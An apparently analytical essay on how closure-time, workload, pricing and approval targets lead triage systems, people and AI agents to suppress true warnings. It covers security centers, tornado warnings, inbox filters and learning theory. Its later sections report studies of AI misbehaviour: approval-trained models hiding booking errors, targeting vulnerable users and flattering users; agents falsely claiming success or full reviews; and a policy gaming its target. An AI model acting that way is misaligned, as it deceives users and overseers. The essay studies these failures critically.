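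There is little direct evidence. In *Mismatched SOCs*, Gwavava and Morin (2025) studied one university's security center. They interviewed its leaders about what they wanted from analysts, turned the answers into a survey that rated each analyst on a five-point scale, and compared the ratings with figures such as mean time to remediation, tickets handled and time spent on false alarms. The analysts with the best figures did not necessarily do the most for the center's goals, and analysts appeared to have an incentive to depart from those goals to improve their figures. Because the study compared the figures with ratings rather than a count of missed attacks, it supports the claim that the figures and the goals diverge but doesn't measure how many true alarms are missed as a result.

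Good replacements for these targets are hard to find. *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences the response to security incidents, also concludes that managers often judge analysts by inadequate metrics, which causes stress and misaligned priorities. It recommends measuring improvement instead, for example by a fall in recurring incidents or a rise in automation coverage. But both measures can improve for the wrong reasons. Recurrences that nobody recognizes are not recorded, and automation coverage rises whenever software closes more alarms without anyone seeing them.

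### Paying for each resolution

Pricing can create the same incentive as a target. Several companies sell AI agents that answer customer-support messages, and they charge for each "resolution". Most messages concern orders and passwords, but occasionally a customer reports that a charger has started to smoke. Suppose the agent replies with a link to an article on charging problems and the customer, annoyed, never writes again. The seller gets paid for that conversation only if silence counts as a resolution.

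Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out when Intercom charges for its agent, Fin. Intercom charges the buyer $0.99 when a customer confirms that an answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. It calls the second case an assumed resolution. The charge applies even if the customer left in frustration, unless Fin detected the frustration and handed the conversation to a person. If the buyer has set Fin to collect details before a handover, Intercom can also charge when a customer asks for a person but gives up without supplying those details. Intercom cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. When a buyer uses Fin with another company's help desk, 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer counts as an assumed resolution.

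HubSpot used to charge $1.00 per conversation and now charges $0.50 per resolved conversation. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation counts as resolved if the agent shared a source or performed an action and the visitor did not trigger a handover within 72 hours of their last message. A complaint after those 72 hours does not change the status. If an employee notices the conversation and assigns it to a colleague, that alone does not prevent the charge, because only a handover triggered by the visitor counts. Gorgias likewise charges if the customer has not needed a person within 72 hours.

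Other companies require more than silence. Since May 18, 2026, Zendesk has had a language model review each conversation after 72 hours without a follow-up, and Zendesk charges only if the model judges that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Previously, Zendesk counted one type of automatic reply as a resolution if it went unanswered for 72 hours. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer and a favorable assessment from a language model, although Atlassian does not yet charge for its agent. These checks should catch replies that obviously missed the point, but they rely on the transcript, which doesn't show what happened to the charger.

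Zendesk's change also shows how a dashboard can improve because a definition changed. Zendesk (2026) calls a conversation "verified" if it passes the model's check and "contained" if it did not pass but the customer went quiet. The old resolution rate counted only verified conversations, while the new one counts both. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 150 are contained, the rate rises from 40% to 55% even though no customer got better help. Zendesk told its customers to expect a rise and recalculated up to two years of past data, so the dashboard is internally consistent. Somebody who compares the new rate with a figure in last year's board report could still be misled.

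Under these pricing rules, the seller often earns a resolution fee when a customer goes silent, but not when its agent makes an ordinary escalation. That doesn't mean the companies train their agents to avoid escalating, and a seller whose agent buried safety complaints would risk losing its customers. Intercom's pricing partly corrects the incentive to avoid escalation, because the company charges the same $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the buyer has set up to end in a handover. A buyer who writes such a procedure for any mention of smoke or injury removes the seller's financial reason to prefer silence in those cases.

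### Workload and the benign-escalation fraction

Workload targets measure how many alarms reach analysts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) defines investigation load as the share of all alarms that triage sends to an analyst, and points out that a system that dismissed every alarm would have a load of zero. It therefore reports the load alongside the miss rate. It also reports the share of closed alarms that are harmless, but this figure, like plain accuracy, reveals little when attacks are rare.

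Another measure, the benign-escalation fraction, measures only wasted effort. It is one minus precision, the quantity that Ghifiardi and Rachman capped, and a system can bring it to zero by escalating only the obvious true alarms. If 20 of 1,000 alarms are true and three of those are unmistakable, a system that escalates only those three scores zero and misses the other 17.

Human analysts can produce the same result. Ghifiardi and Rachman also had four of the telecommunications operator's analysts judge old alarms without seeing the models' scores. Two analysts reviewed alarms from the groups that the isolation forest ranked highest, and neither escalated a false alarm. One escalated about 50 of 826 alarms and caught 16% of the threats, and the other caught 35%. A manager who ranked analysts by false escalations would put both above a colleague who caught 99.9% of the threats in a different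 set but was wrong in a fifth of the escalations.

The failure is hard to see on a dashboard that shows only percentages. Suppose a center escalates 1,000 alarms in March, of which 50 are true, and 60 in April, of which 30 are true. Workload has fallen by 94% and precision has risen from 5% to 50%. The count of true alarms is the number to watch, and it has dropped from 50 to 30, either because there were fewer attacks or because triage closed some true alarms. Even this count helps little with rare safety signals, because if one arrives each year, a month without any looks normal.

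### A learned policy that scored both 0.000 and 0.503

Ghifiardi and Rachman also used reinforcement learning to train a policy, and the results show how much a workload figure can depend on the unit of counting. The reward was weighted 0.6 for covering threats, 0.2 for speed and 0.2 for avoiding false alarms. Elsewhere in the study, the same three weights are labelled detection, benign escalation and workload. Most of the weight was on catching threats, but in the second and longer stage of training, the researchers switched to a reward they had aligned with the benign-escalation fraction.

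They tested the policy on the same 74,909 alarms as the isolation forest, about half of them threats. The alarms fall into 503 clusters, and those in each cluster have identical values for seven simple features, such as the time of day and whether a login was involved. On its 32 top-ranked clusters, the policy had a benign-escalation fraction of 0.000, the best of the three methods. Yet its ranking score, the chance that it places a randomly chosen threat above a randomly chosen harmless alarm, was 0.488, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. Among the 10,487 individual alarms it ranked highest, the benign-escalation fraction was 0.503, about what random selection would give.

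Ghifiardi and Rachman attribute the gap to ties. Alarms in the same cluster get the same score, so a cut-off after a fixed number of alarms splits some cluster arbitrarily, and they regard the cluster figures as the valid ones. But ties can't explain the whole gap. The policy's fraction stays at zero until it has included nearly 300 clusters, which hold about 10,900 alarms. If those contained no false alarms, no way of breaking ties within them could make half of the top 10,487 false. In the exercise with human analysts, the researchers drew 3,027 alarms from the policy's top 32 clusters, and only 43.3% were threats. The 0.000 therefore doesn't measure the share of an analyst's reviews that would be wasted, and the study does not reconcile the figures. A buyer should ask for results per alarm, or per case if analysts handle a whole cluster at once.

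The researchers consider the ranking score unsuitable for this policy because they trained the policy to keep the benign-escalation fraction low, not to reproduce the analysts' verdicts. They describe the training accurately, but that objective is the danger for an owner, since the policy met its target while ranking threats no better than chance.

Ghifiardi and Rachman are more hopeful, and argue that the methods complement one another because each puts different clusters at the top. The policy and the isolation forest shared 0.21 of their top 32 clusters on average, where chance alone would give two. The forest shared none with the third method, an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct harmless alarms and flags those it reconstructs badly. They recommend running the methods together, because an attacker who had learned to evade one might still set off another.

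Combining methods is reasonable, but low overlap helps only if each method adds real threats. Threats made up 94.9% of the alarms that only the forest selected and 88.6% of those that only the autoencoder selected. For the policy, the share was 28.6%, well below the 50% in the full test set. Ghifiardi and Rachman reply that these alarms represent a distinct kind of threat that the other methods miss. The policy did add about 1,900 threats, but it also added about 4,800 false alarms. The case for combining the forest with the autoencoder is much stronger.

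### Tornado warnings after 2011

Pressure to cut false alarms can also lower detection when people make the decisions. The US National Weather Service has official goals for tornado detection, false alarms and lead time, the notice people get before a tornado forms. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) examines its record from 1986 to 2016. The share of tornadoes with advance warning rose from about a quarter to 70% in 2011, then fell to 62.5% in 2012 and averaged about 50% from 2013 to 2016. For tornadoes warned in advance, average lead time fell from 18.8 minutes to 15.6 minutes after 2011. The share of warnings that proved false also fell.

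Brooks and Correia separate forecasters' skill at identifying tornado-producing storms from the amount of evidence they require before issuing a warning. Either could have changed, but the figures fit constant skill and a higher threshold. About three quarters of warnings were false at the time, and at that rate their model implies that lowering the false-alarm share by one percentage point lowers the detection rate by about two points.

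The timing also fits, since calls for fewer false alarms followed the tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri. Warnings for severe thunderstorms, where there was no such emphasis, changed little or not at all in 2012. Differences in tornado strength explain less than a tenth of the drop in detection. The default length of a warning also fell from 45 to 30 minutes, which reduced advance detection and lead time, but Brooks and Correia consider the higher threshold more important. They infer the higher threshold from the pattern of warnings, not from forecasters' accounts, and call the new emphasis "apparent". A regional follow-up by Kennedy, Brooks and Correia (2019), in *NWS Tornado Warnings*, also found a significant fall in both false alarms and detection from 2012.

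Detection fell most for the weakest tornadoes, which forecasters had always found harder to warn of. That limits the harm from missed warnings, because weak tornadoes do less damage. But a triage system that misses faint signals may also miss serious intrusions.

Tornadoes also leave visible damage, so the Weather Service can learn of many of its misses. Its official lead time counts a tornado without a warning as zero minutes, so a miss makes the average worse, whereas a missed attack is left out of a security center's response time. The Weather Service's detection rate still fell, and there is less to prevent such a fall where misses stay hidden and don't worsen the score.

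### The case for both targets

Organizations adopt these targets for good reasons. At the center that *SherAgent* describes, hundreds of high-priority alarms a day remain after filtering, and an analyst needs 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity one. Three hundred of them would take 50 to 100 hours, a full day's work for 6 to 13 people. The ten hours spent on five doubtful tickets in the closure-time example would cover at least 30 such alarms, one of which might be an attack in progress. A center that never tracks how long its analysts take, or how much of their work is wasted, will also miss real threats.

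Delay is also harmful. *CORTEX* (2025), which describes a team of cooperating language models for triage, argues for faster and more precise triage by citing IBM's estimate that organizations take 241 days to identify and contain a breach. But those days include the time before anyone recognizes the breach, and hastily dismissing alarms would lengthen that time.

Speed is therefore safest as a measure of waiting, such as the time before someone opens an alarm, or of the response to real attacks. Chismon prefers measuring the response to real attacks. Few attacks should get far into a well-defended organization, so he recommends adding exercises in which testers imitate attackers, either covertly or in cooperation with the defenders. For workload, Ndichu and colleagues recommend reporting queue reductions from a filter only at a fixed miss rate, which works like a recall floor. They also recommend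 testing filters on alarms that arrived after the training data and reporting how performance declines over time. With the miss rate fixed, a shorter queue is a real gain as long as the test includes the rare kinds of alarm.

Closure time and analyst workload are harmless for deciding how many people to hire or which detection rules to rewrite. They cause trouble when they determine an analyst's bonus, a seller's fee or a model's reward, because someone then gains by closing doubtful alarms quickly. A center that has to keep a closure-time target can exclude doubtful cases from it. Analysts would mark a ticket as doubtful, which stops its clock, and the center would report the number and age of such tickets separately. Some analysts will overuse the mark, but a manager can see that in the count, whereas a wrongly closed alarm looks like any other closed ticket.

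## Inbox calm and user satisfaction as targets

Mail and notification filters usually have no tickets to close, so their makers judge them by how users respond. They can measure how often users act on the messages a filter puts first, how long users spend reading, or how many users like the result. These figures are easy to collect, but none of them measures harm. A safety warning often scores poorly on them because it may come from a stranger and is unpleasant to read.

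### How Priority Inbox defined importance

Gmail's Priority Inbox dates from 2010. Its designers, Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater, define a message's importance in *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* as the probability that the user will act on it within a set time window. Acting includes opening the message, replying to it or correcting the filter by hand. The window begins less than 24 hours after delivery and lasts for some days. Users don't have to label anything, which was one of the aims.

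The filter predicts this probability from a weighted sum, s, of the message's features. One feature is the share of the sender's mail that the recipient reads. Others record whether the recipient began the conversation, or whether the subject line contains words the recipient has recently responded to. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts s into a probability.

Suppose a message from a stranger has a sum of −1, which gives a probability of 27%, and a sender whose mail the recipient nearly always reads adds 2, which raises the probability to 73%. A note about a missing machine guard would then score 73% from the shift manager and 27% from a temporary worker who had never written before. A columnist for the technology site Xconomy gave up on Priority Inbox in 2011 partly because it often put mail from first-time correspondents in the "Everything Else" section. The columnist had to apologize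 to people for finding their messages months later.

Google's definition counts opening a message as acting on it, so a warning that someone reads but doesn't answer is still treated as important. A filter that counted only replies would score it low. Google's definition works against warnings that nobody opens. If a user is active in Gmail but ignores a message, training treats it as unimportant and tends to lower the scores of similar ones. A vague subject line could be enough to cause this, and the definition doesn't account for the harm the message might have prevented.

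The filter also needs a cut-off between important and unimportant mail. Aberdeen and colleagues found that users disagree about how bad it is to miss an important message compared with seeing an unimportant one, and that their behavior doesn't reveal which error they would rather accept. The filter therefore adjusts each user's cut-off when they repeatedly mark messages as important or repeatedly mark them as unimportant. Somebody who keeps marking newsletters as unimportant can unintentionally raise the cut-off for safety reports too.

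As tuned, the filter's miss rate was three to four times the rate at which it wrongly promoted mail. Aberdeen and colleagues argue that people open plenty of mail they don't consider important, so many of these misses were correct from the user's point of view. That is plausible, but they don't break the misses down by type of message, so a few warnings could be among them. They also note that the filter was 2% or 3% more accurate for people who actively used it, because its ranking influenced what they opened.

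Google reported the benefits of Priority Inbox as time saved. About 2,000 employees who used it spent 6% less time reading mail than colleagues with similar volumes, and 13% less time on unimportant mail. *A Priority Inbox update* (Takacsi-Nagy, 2010) reported that Gmail users in general spent 15% less time reading mail. Burying a warning would have slightly improved all these figures, because users would have spent less time reading.

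### How newer inboxes choose

Google announced AI Inbox in January 2026, as Munis (2026) reported in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*. It gives users a briefing of things to do and topics to catch up on. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it identifies a user's "VIPs" from signals such as the people they email often, their contacts list and relationships it can infer from message text. Google's examples of high-stakes items are a bill due tomorrow and a reminder from the dentist.

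The first two signals favor people the user already knows, which again puts the temporary worker at a disadvantage. But a language model can also read the message, and a plain statement that a press is running without its guard might move that message to the top. Google doesn't explain in its announcement how the feature weighs a stranger's alarming message against a friend's routine one, or whether clicks and ratings train the selection.

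Apple's mail program can place "Priority Messages" above the rest of the inbox. Apple describes them as time-sensitive, giving a same-day dinner invitation and a boarding pass as examples, but doesn't explain how the software recognizes them. A separate setting, Reduce Interruptions, shows only notifications that might need immediate attention and silences the others. Users can override it, and notifications they have specifically allowed always get through. That protects alarms the user can name in advance, such as those from a gas-leak app. Priority Notifications lists important notifications separately on the lock screen, and was off by default when MacRumors described the test version in February 2025.

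Nearly all of these examples have a deadline. A report that a supervisor is signing off on inspections that never took place may matter far more than a boarding pass, but it has no deadline. A filter that ranks by urgency can therefore demote a serious warning every day until the harm occurs, even if it interprets every word correctly.

Inbox software can rank messages by medical urgency instead of inferring importance from relationships or deadlines. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) describes models that sort patients' messages to their clinic, using comparisons in which experts judged which of two messages was more medically urgent. A message's rank then doesn't depend on whether anybody enjoys reading it. In the test pairs, one patient was clearly more urgent, so the results provide little evidence about ambiguous messages. A low-urgency message could also stay at the bottom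 indefinitely unless the system considers how long it has waited.

### What a satisfaction score pays for

Suppose a filter's maker asks users to rate the warnings they see. A true warning scores +1, a false one scores −1, and a withheld one scores 0 because nobody rates it. If p is the probability that a warning is true, showing it scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average. This is better than withholding it only if p is above 50%, the same threshold as for plain accuracy.

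This assumes that people reward every true warning. Some will mark a true warning down because it implicates a colleague, stops a production line or creates a week of work. If a fraction u of recipients do this, a true warning earns 1 − 2u on average, and showing a warning scores better than silence only when p > 1 / (2(1 − u)).

| Share of recipients who rate a true warning down | Break-even probability |
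|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% or more | Showing never scores better |

At 50%, even a warning that is certainly true has an expected score of zero, and any doubt about it makes the expected score negative. This objective therefore suppresses the most unwelcome warnings most strongly, however reliable they are.

The more basic problem is that people can rate only the warnings they see. Suppose 50 of 1,000 doubtful warnings are true, and recipients give a thumbs-up to every true warning and a thumbs-down to every false one. Showing them all scores −900, from 50 thumbs-up and 950 thumbs-down. Withholding them all scores 0, because nobody has anything to rate, including the 50 people who needed a warning. Silence would therefore look better than it is even if users were perfectly fair.

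### What training on approval does to chat models

Much of the evidence on approval as a target comes from research on chatbot sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In a prominent case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025 and began to withdraw it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

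OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the effect of the ratings can't be separated from the effects of those changes.

In OpenAI's review before release, the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because the users' response was positive. Someone who both trains and evaluates a triage filter on users' ratings has a similar problem, because the evaluation will miss the same failures that the ratings missed in training.

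Sycophancy research had given reason to expect this. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues from 2024 that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues then work out when training amplifies this preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training moves the chatbot toward answers with high predicted reward. Let q be the share of answers that agree with a user's false belief before training, G the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, and β the strength of the training. When β is small, the share of agreeing answers changes by roughly:

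β × q(1 − q) × G

Agreement therefore grows if the reward favors agreeing and shrinks if it favors correcting. To see which is more common, the researchers took factual questions in which the user had either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of several answers. Giving it more answers to choose from increased agreement on the questions where it favored agreeing and reduced agreement on the others.

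Approval training thus doesn't always make a model more agreeable, since the reward favored correction on most of these questions. If the same mathematics holds for a filter, the effect will depend on the type of warning. When a type is usually false or often unwelcome, withholding the warning earns a higher reward than showing it in the rating example, so training would increase withholding. Because of the factor q(1 − q), a filter that almost never withholds that type would at first be slow to learn to withhold it.

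The reward models learn this preference from people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. *ELEPHANT* (2025) reports that human preference datasets used in training also reward such answers. Models in that study used indirect language in 87% of their answers to people seeking personal advice, compared with 20% for human advisers.

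Newer models still soften criticism, and how much depends on how people access them. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 1,000 accounts of personal conflicts in which an online community had blamed the writer. They submitted each account through both the consumer website and the programming interface that developers use. All four models softened their criticism more often on the website, by 31 percentage points for Claude. The gap varied on other measures, and DeepSeek sided with both parties to the same conflict far less often on its website (43%) than through the programming interface (82%). The study can't identify the cause. Buyers of a triage tool built on such a model have reason to test the finished product, because results from the programming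 interface may not carry over.

### Agents and summarizers that drop or soften bad news

A booking experiment comes closest to the triage problem. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting the model had to make a booking, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if it had never tried to book.

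The researchers then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful-looking conversations from the training data. This stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. In another setting, where a chatbot acted as a therapist, only 2% of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behavior. It learned to recognize those users and encourage the behavior, while treating the others appropriately. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little or no change in the trained models.

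The therapy result suggests that a filter trained on a whole company's ratings might learn to withhold bad news only from the few managers who give it low ratings. An auditor could easily overlook this because average recall would hardly change, though those managers may be the people with the power to act. The evidence is indirect, because the users were simulated and the chatbot wasn't filtering mail.

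AI agents also leave out bad news when researchers haven't trained them on ratings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by models from eight families. In tests where only the agent could change the system, the agent had reported success in 44% to 52% of the failures. The share was 3% in a test where the simulated customer could check the system independently. The tasks also differed, so the ability to check may not explain the whole gap. But the comparison fits the idea that a hidden failure is easier to leave out.

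A more ordinary fault is that an agent may report on an inbox without reading all of it. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents reviewing a set of files left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap. A mail agent that behaved this way would give the user a calm summary of an inbox it had only partly read.

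A wish for approval does not explain all of this. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed, agents invented a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure, and adding one sentence to the instructions reduced the dishonesty about tenfold. If approval-seeking were the main cause, a clear error message should have made much less difference.

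Summarizers change the tone of bad news, though the evidence on warnings is mixed. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared 13,777 political news articles with three browsers' summaries of them.

| Tone | Articles with this tone whose summary reduced it | Articles without it whose summary added it |
|---|---|---|
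| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Fear is the tone closest to a warning, and the summarizers changed it least. In two of the browsers, the rates of removing and adding fear differed by only three to five points, and the program that measured fear matched human readers' judgments just 74% of the time. The earlier *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that models shifted the tone of news interviews in both directions and tended to play down praise in product reviews. Together, the two studies suggest that models flatten tone more than they make it cheerful.

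A flat tone still matters when a report is ambiguous, because the writer's alarm may be the main clue that something is wrong. But neither finding shows that summarizers drop the warning itself. Xia and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of summary sentences that the article supported, which was 82.8%. That is closer to precision than to recall, so a summary could score 100% while omitting the one sentence about faulty brakes.

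No published experiment appears to have trained a mail or alarm filter on users' ratings and then counted the true warnings it withheld. The evidence for chatbots is good, but applying it to triage is an inference from the shared incentive. The effect may also be weaker in triage, because a filter passes on what somebody else wrote, and users may blame the sender for bad news and still rate the filter well for delivering it. In the rating example, that would mean a small u. Even then, users would mark the filter down for false alarms and would not rate the warnings it withheld.

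### When users punish a missed warning

A defender of satisfaction scores can reply that users care about being warned. Someone who learns that the filter hid a report before an accident will be furious, so a filter that hides warnings should eventually lose approval. Priority Inbox let users register such complaints through manual corrections, which its designers gave more weight in training than ordinary behavior.

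To include this in the rating example, suppose users discover a share d of the withheld true warnings and the filter loses m points for each discovery. Showing a warning then scores better than silence when p > 1 / (2(1 − u) + dm). If half of recipients mark a true warning down, the break-even probability is as follows:

| Withheld true warnings that users discover | A discovery costs 1 point | A discovery costs 100 points |
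|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 1% |
| One in 20 | 95% | 17% |
| One in 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% |
| None | Showing never scores better | Showing never scores better |

If users discover every miss, one angry thumbs-down for each brings the break-even back to 50%, where it stood with fair ratings. That is still far too high for a serious harm, and if users discover only one miss in 20, the thumbs-down barely helps. A heavy penalty works well when users are nearly certain to discover a miss, but discovery depends on the kind of harm, as it does with ransomware and data theft. Users soon notice that a filter hid a message about a flight change, but they may never learn that anyone had warned them of a falsified inspection.

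The system also has to connect the complaint to the decision that caused it. Priority Inbox left the hidden message in the mailbox, so the Xconomy columnist could eventually find it, but only months later. The published formula does not learn from actions outside its window of some days, although a run of late corrections could still move the user's cut-off. A user who reads only an AI briefing is less likely to come across the message at all.

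In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback given after the outcome corrects the problem. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger language model played the shopper. When the shopper rated the advice immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One trained model told a shopper who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K resolution, though neither did.

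When the simulated shopper saw what the purchase had delivered before giving a rating, satisfaction and real value rose together, and the model disclosed that no option was 8K. An online study with human participants also favored the delayed ratings. The correction therefore works when the evaluator sees the outcome first. In triage, someone would have to show users what happened after the warnings they never received, including those that led to nothing. Otherwise, the ratings would reflect only the misses that happened to come to light.

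Liang and colleagues also found that simulated outcomes can replace real ones, as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user. A safety team would then not have to wait for accidents. But the simulator has to give rare harm a realistic probability. If it predicts that a missing machine guard will cause no harm, the delayed rating will reward silence just as the immediate one did.

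Measuring satisfaction over a longer period doesn't help if users never recognize the mistake. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Yet in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people who had talked to the sycophantic model came away more convinced they were in the right and more willing to use the model again. The study measured intentions after a single conversation, so it can't rule out later regret, but it suggests that continued use is weak evidence that a filter hasn't hidden anything important from its users.

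## Learning from past dismissals

Most triage models learn from an organization's own records. Each old alarm has a disposition, the verdict an analyst recorded when closing or escalating it, and training teaches the model to reproduce these verdicts. The labels take no extra work to collect and contain local knowledge, such as which server runs noisy backups at night. But a disposition records what somebody did with an alarm, which doesn't always match whether the alarm was true.

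### How a miss becomes a correct closure

Triage gets one-sided feedback because somebody investigates the alarms it escalates, and usually finds out whether they were true, but nobody investigates the alarms it closes. The ticketing system usually records a closed alarm as "benign", so if the alarm was true, the miss enters the data as a correct closure. The next model trains on it as another harmless example and rates similar alarms as even less likely to be true.

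Suppose a type of alarm fires when an unfamiliar program reads a computer's stored passwords. It fires 100 times a quarter, and on average three of those alarms are true. That 3% rate is above the break-even probability of 2%, so a person should see all of them. In the quarter before automation, analysts reviewed all 100 but recorded only one as true. They may have misjudged the others, or there may have been fewer true alarms that quarter, since a steady rate of 3% produces one or none in 100 about one time in five. For simplicity, the model's estimate is the share of past alarms of this type labeled "true".

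| | Alarms of this type in the data | Labeled true | Model's estimate | True alarms closed next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 100 | 1 | 1% | 3 |
| First retraining | 200 | 1 | 0.5% | 3 |
| Second retraining | 300 | 1 | 0.33% | 3 |
| Third retraining | 400 | 1 | 0.25% | 3 |

By the third retraining, the system has closed nine true alarms and its estimate is a twelfth of the real rate, but the records show no misses.

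An overestimate would have corrected itself. If analysts had recorded five true alarms in the first quarter, the model would have escalated the next 100, and the new verdicts would have lowered its estimate toward 3%. Underestimates persist because they stop the reviews that could correct them. This happens even though nobody in the example is careless and no bonus or reward is given for staying silent.

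The false labels also slow recovery. If the owner becomes suspicious after the third retraining and sends every alarm of this type to a person, it takes 700 reviews, or seven quarters, for the estimate to rise back to 2%. If the owner had kept the system's own closures out of the training data, the estimate would have stayed at 1% and 100 reviews would have been enough. Leaving out those closures is therefore well worth doing, but it only stops the error from growing. The estimate stays below the break-even point until somebody reviews some of the alarms.

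### The apple-tasting problem

Computer scientists call the formal version of this problem apple tasting. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long first studied it, and *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) extended their results. A learner receives apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. In triage, tasting an apple corresponds to escalating an alarm, and a good apple corresponds to a true alarm.

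The learner must sometimes open alarms that it predicts are false. Suppose one pattern among many is dangerous, and the learner isn't told which. If it always got the true answer afterwards, it could treat everything as harmless, make one mistake when the dangerous pattern appeared, and flag that pattern from then on. Under apple tasting, it gets no feedback on the alarms it closes, so a learner that opens only the alarms it predicts to be true will close every alarm that fits the dangerous pattern.

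So it has to open some alarms that it predicts to be harmless, and a short calculation gives the number. Suppose it opens each of T such alarms at random with probability q. It wastes at most qT reviews. Each true alarm has a chance q of being opened, so on average fewer than 1/q true alarms slip past before the learner opens one and recognizes the pattern. The total number of mistakes is then at most:

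qT + 1/q

The upper bound on wasted reviews plus misses is smallest when q, the share of alarms the learner opens, is 1/√T, where T is the number of alarms. The bound is then 2√T. For 10,000 alarms, the learner should open one in 100, which results in up to about 100 wasted reviews and 100 misses.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's general result has the same form. If a learner with full feedback makes at most M₊ false escalations and M₋ misses over T alarms, an apple-tasting version of it can make at most M₊ + 2√(T × M₋) expected mistakes. With 10,000 alarms, 50 false escalations and one miss, the limit rises from 51 mistakes with full feedback to 250 expected mistakes.

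Raman and colleagues prove that, when some rule available to the learner fits the labels perfectly, the number of mistakes must stay constant, grow like √T or grow in proportion to T. The √T rate does not occur with full feedback. Mistakes grow like √T when the learner is searching for one dangerous pattern. In the reverse problem, where everything is dangerous except one harmless pattern, the learner makes at most one mistake, because it escalates by default and so sees every outcome. Triage can therefore learn what to stop escalating with far fewer mistakes than it needs to learn what to stop closing.

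These bounds treat a miss and a wasted review as equally bad. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 wasted reviews, the quantity to minimize becomes qT + 1,000/q, and the best q for 10,000 alarms rises from 1% to about 32%. This is a worst-case figure for alarms about which the system knows nothing, so it doesn't justify reviewing a third of every queue. But an owner who chooses a 1% spot check because it sounds prudent has implicitly assumed that misses do little harm.

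The 1/q in the formula is a number of true alarms, not days, so random checks can take a very long time to catch a rare safety signal. If a type of alarm is true once a year, a 1% random check will take about 100 years, on average, to include a true one. Random checks are therefore close to useless for discovering harm that happens once, though they work well for harm that recurs.

Chase and Mehalel (2025) show in *Deterministic Apple Tasting* that a learner doesn't strictly need randomness. For the one-pattern problem, it can count how often it has closed an alarm that a given suspicion would have escalated, and open the next one when the count reaches √T. Giving up randomness adds few mistakes when labels are clean, but it can add many when labels are noisy and even the best available rule makes k mistakes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a randomized learner's mistakes on the harder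 problems grow like k + √T, and a deterministic learner's like √(kT) + √T. With T = 10,000 alarms and k = 100, these expressions give 200 and 1,100. Alarm labels are noisy, which favors choosing at random over using a deterministic rule.

In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026), the learner chooses the order of the cases, as a team can when it works through a backlog. The number of mistakes can then grow at four possible rates instead of three, and the new rate is at most logarithmic. Choosing the order helps with some problems, but by the paper's criteria, searching for one dangerous pattern still leads to about √T mistakes over T cases. In a backlog with 100 kinds of alarm and 100 alarms of each kind, opening one of every kind wastes up to 100 reviews, and skipping a kind risks 100 misses, whatever order the team works in.

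All of these results assume that opening an alarm reveals the truth. In a working security center, it reveals an analyst's verdict.

### What "benign" can mean

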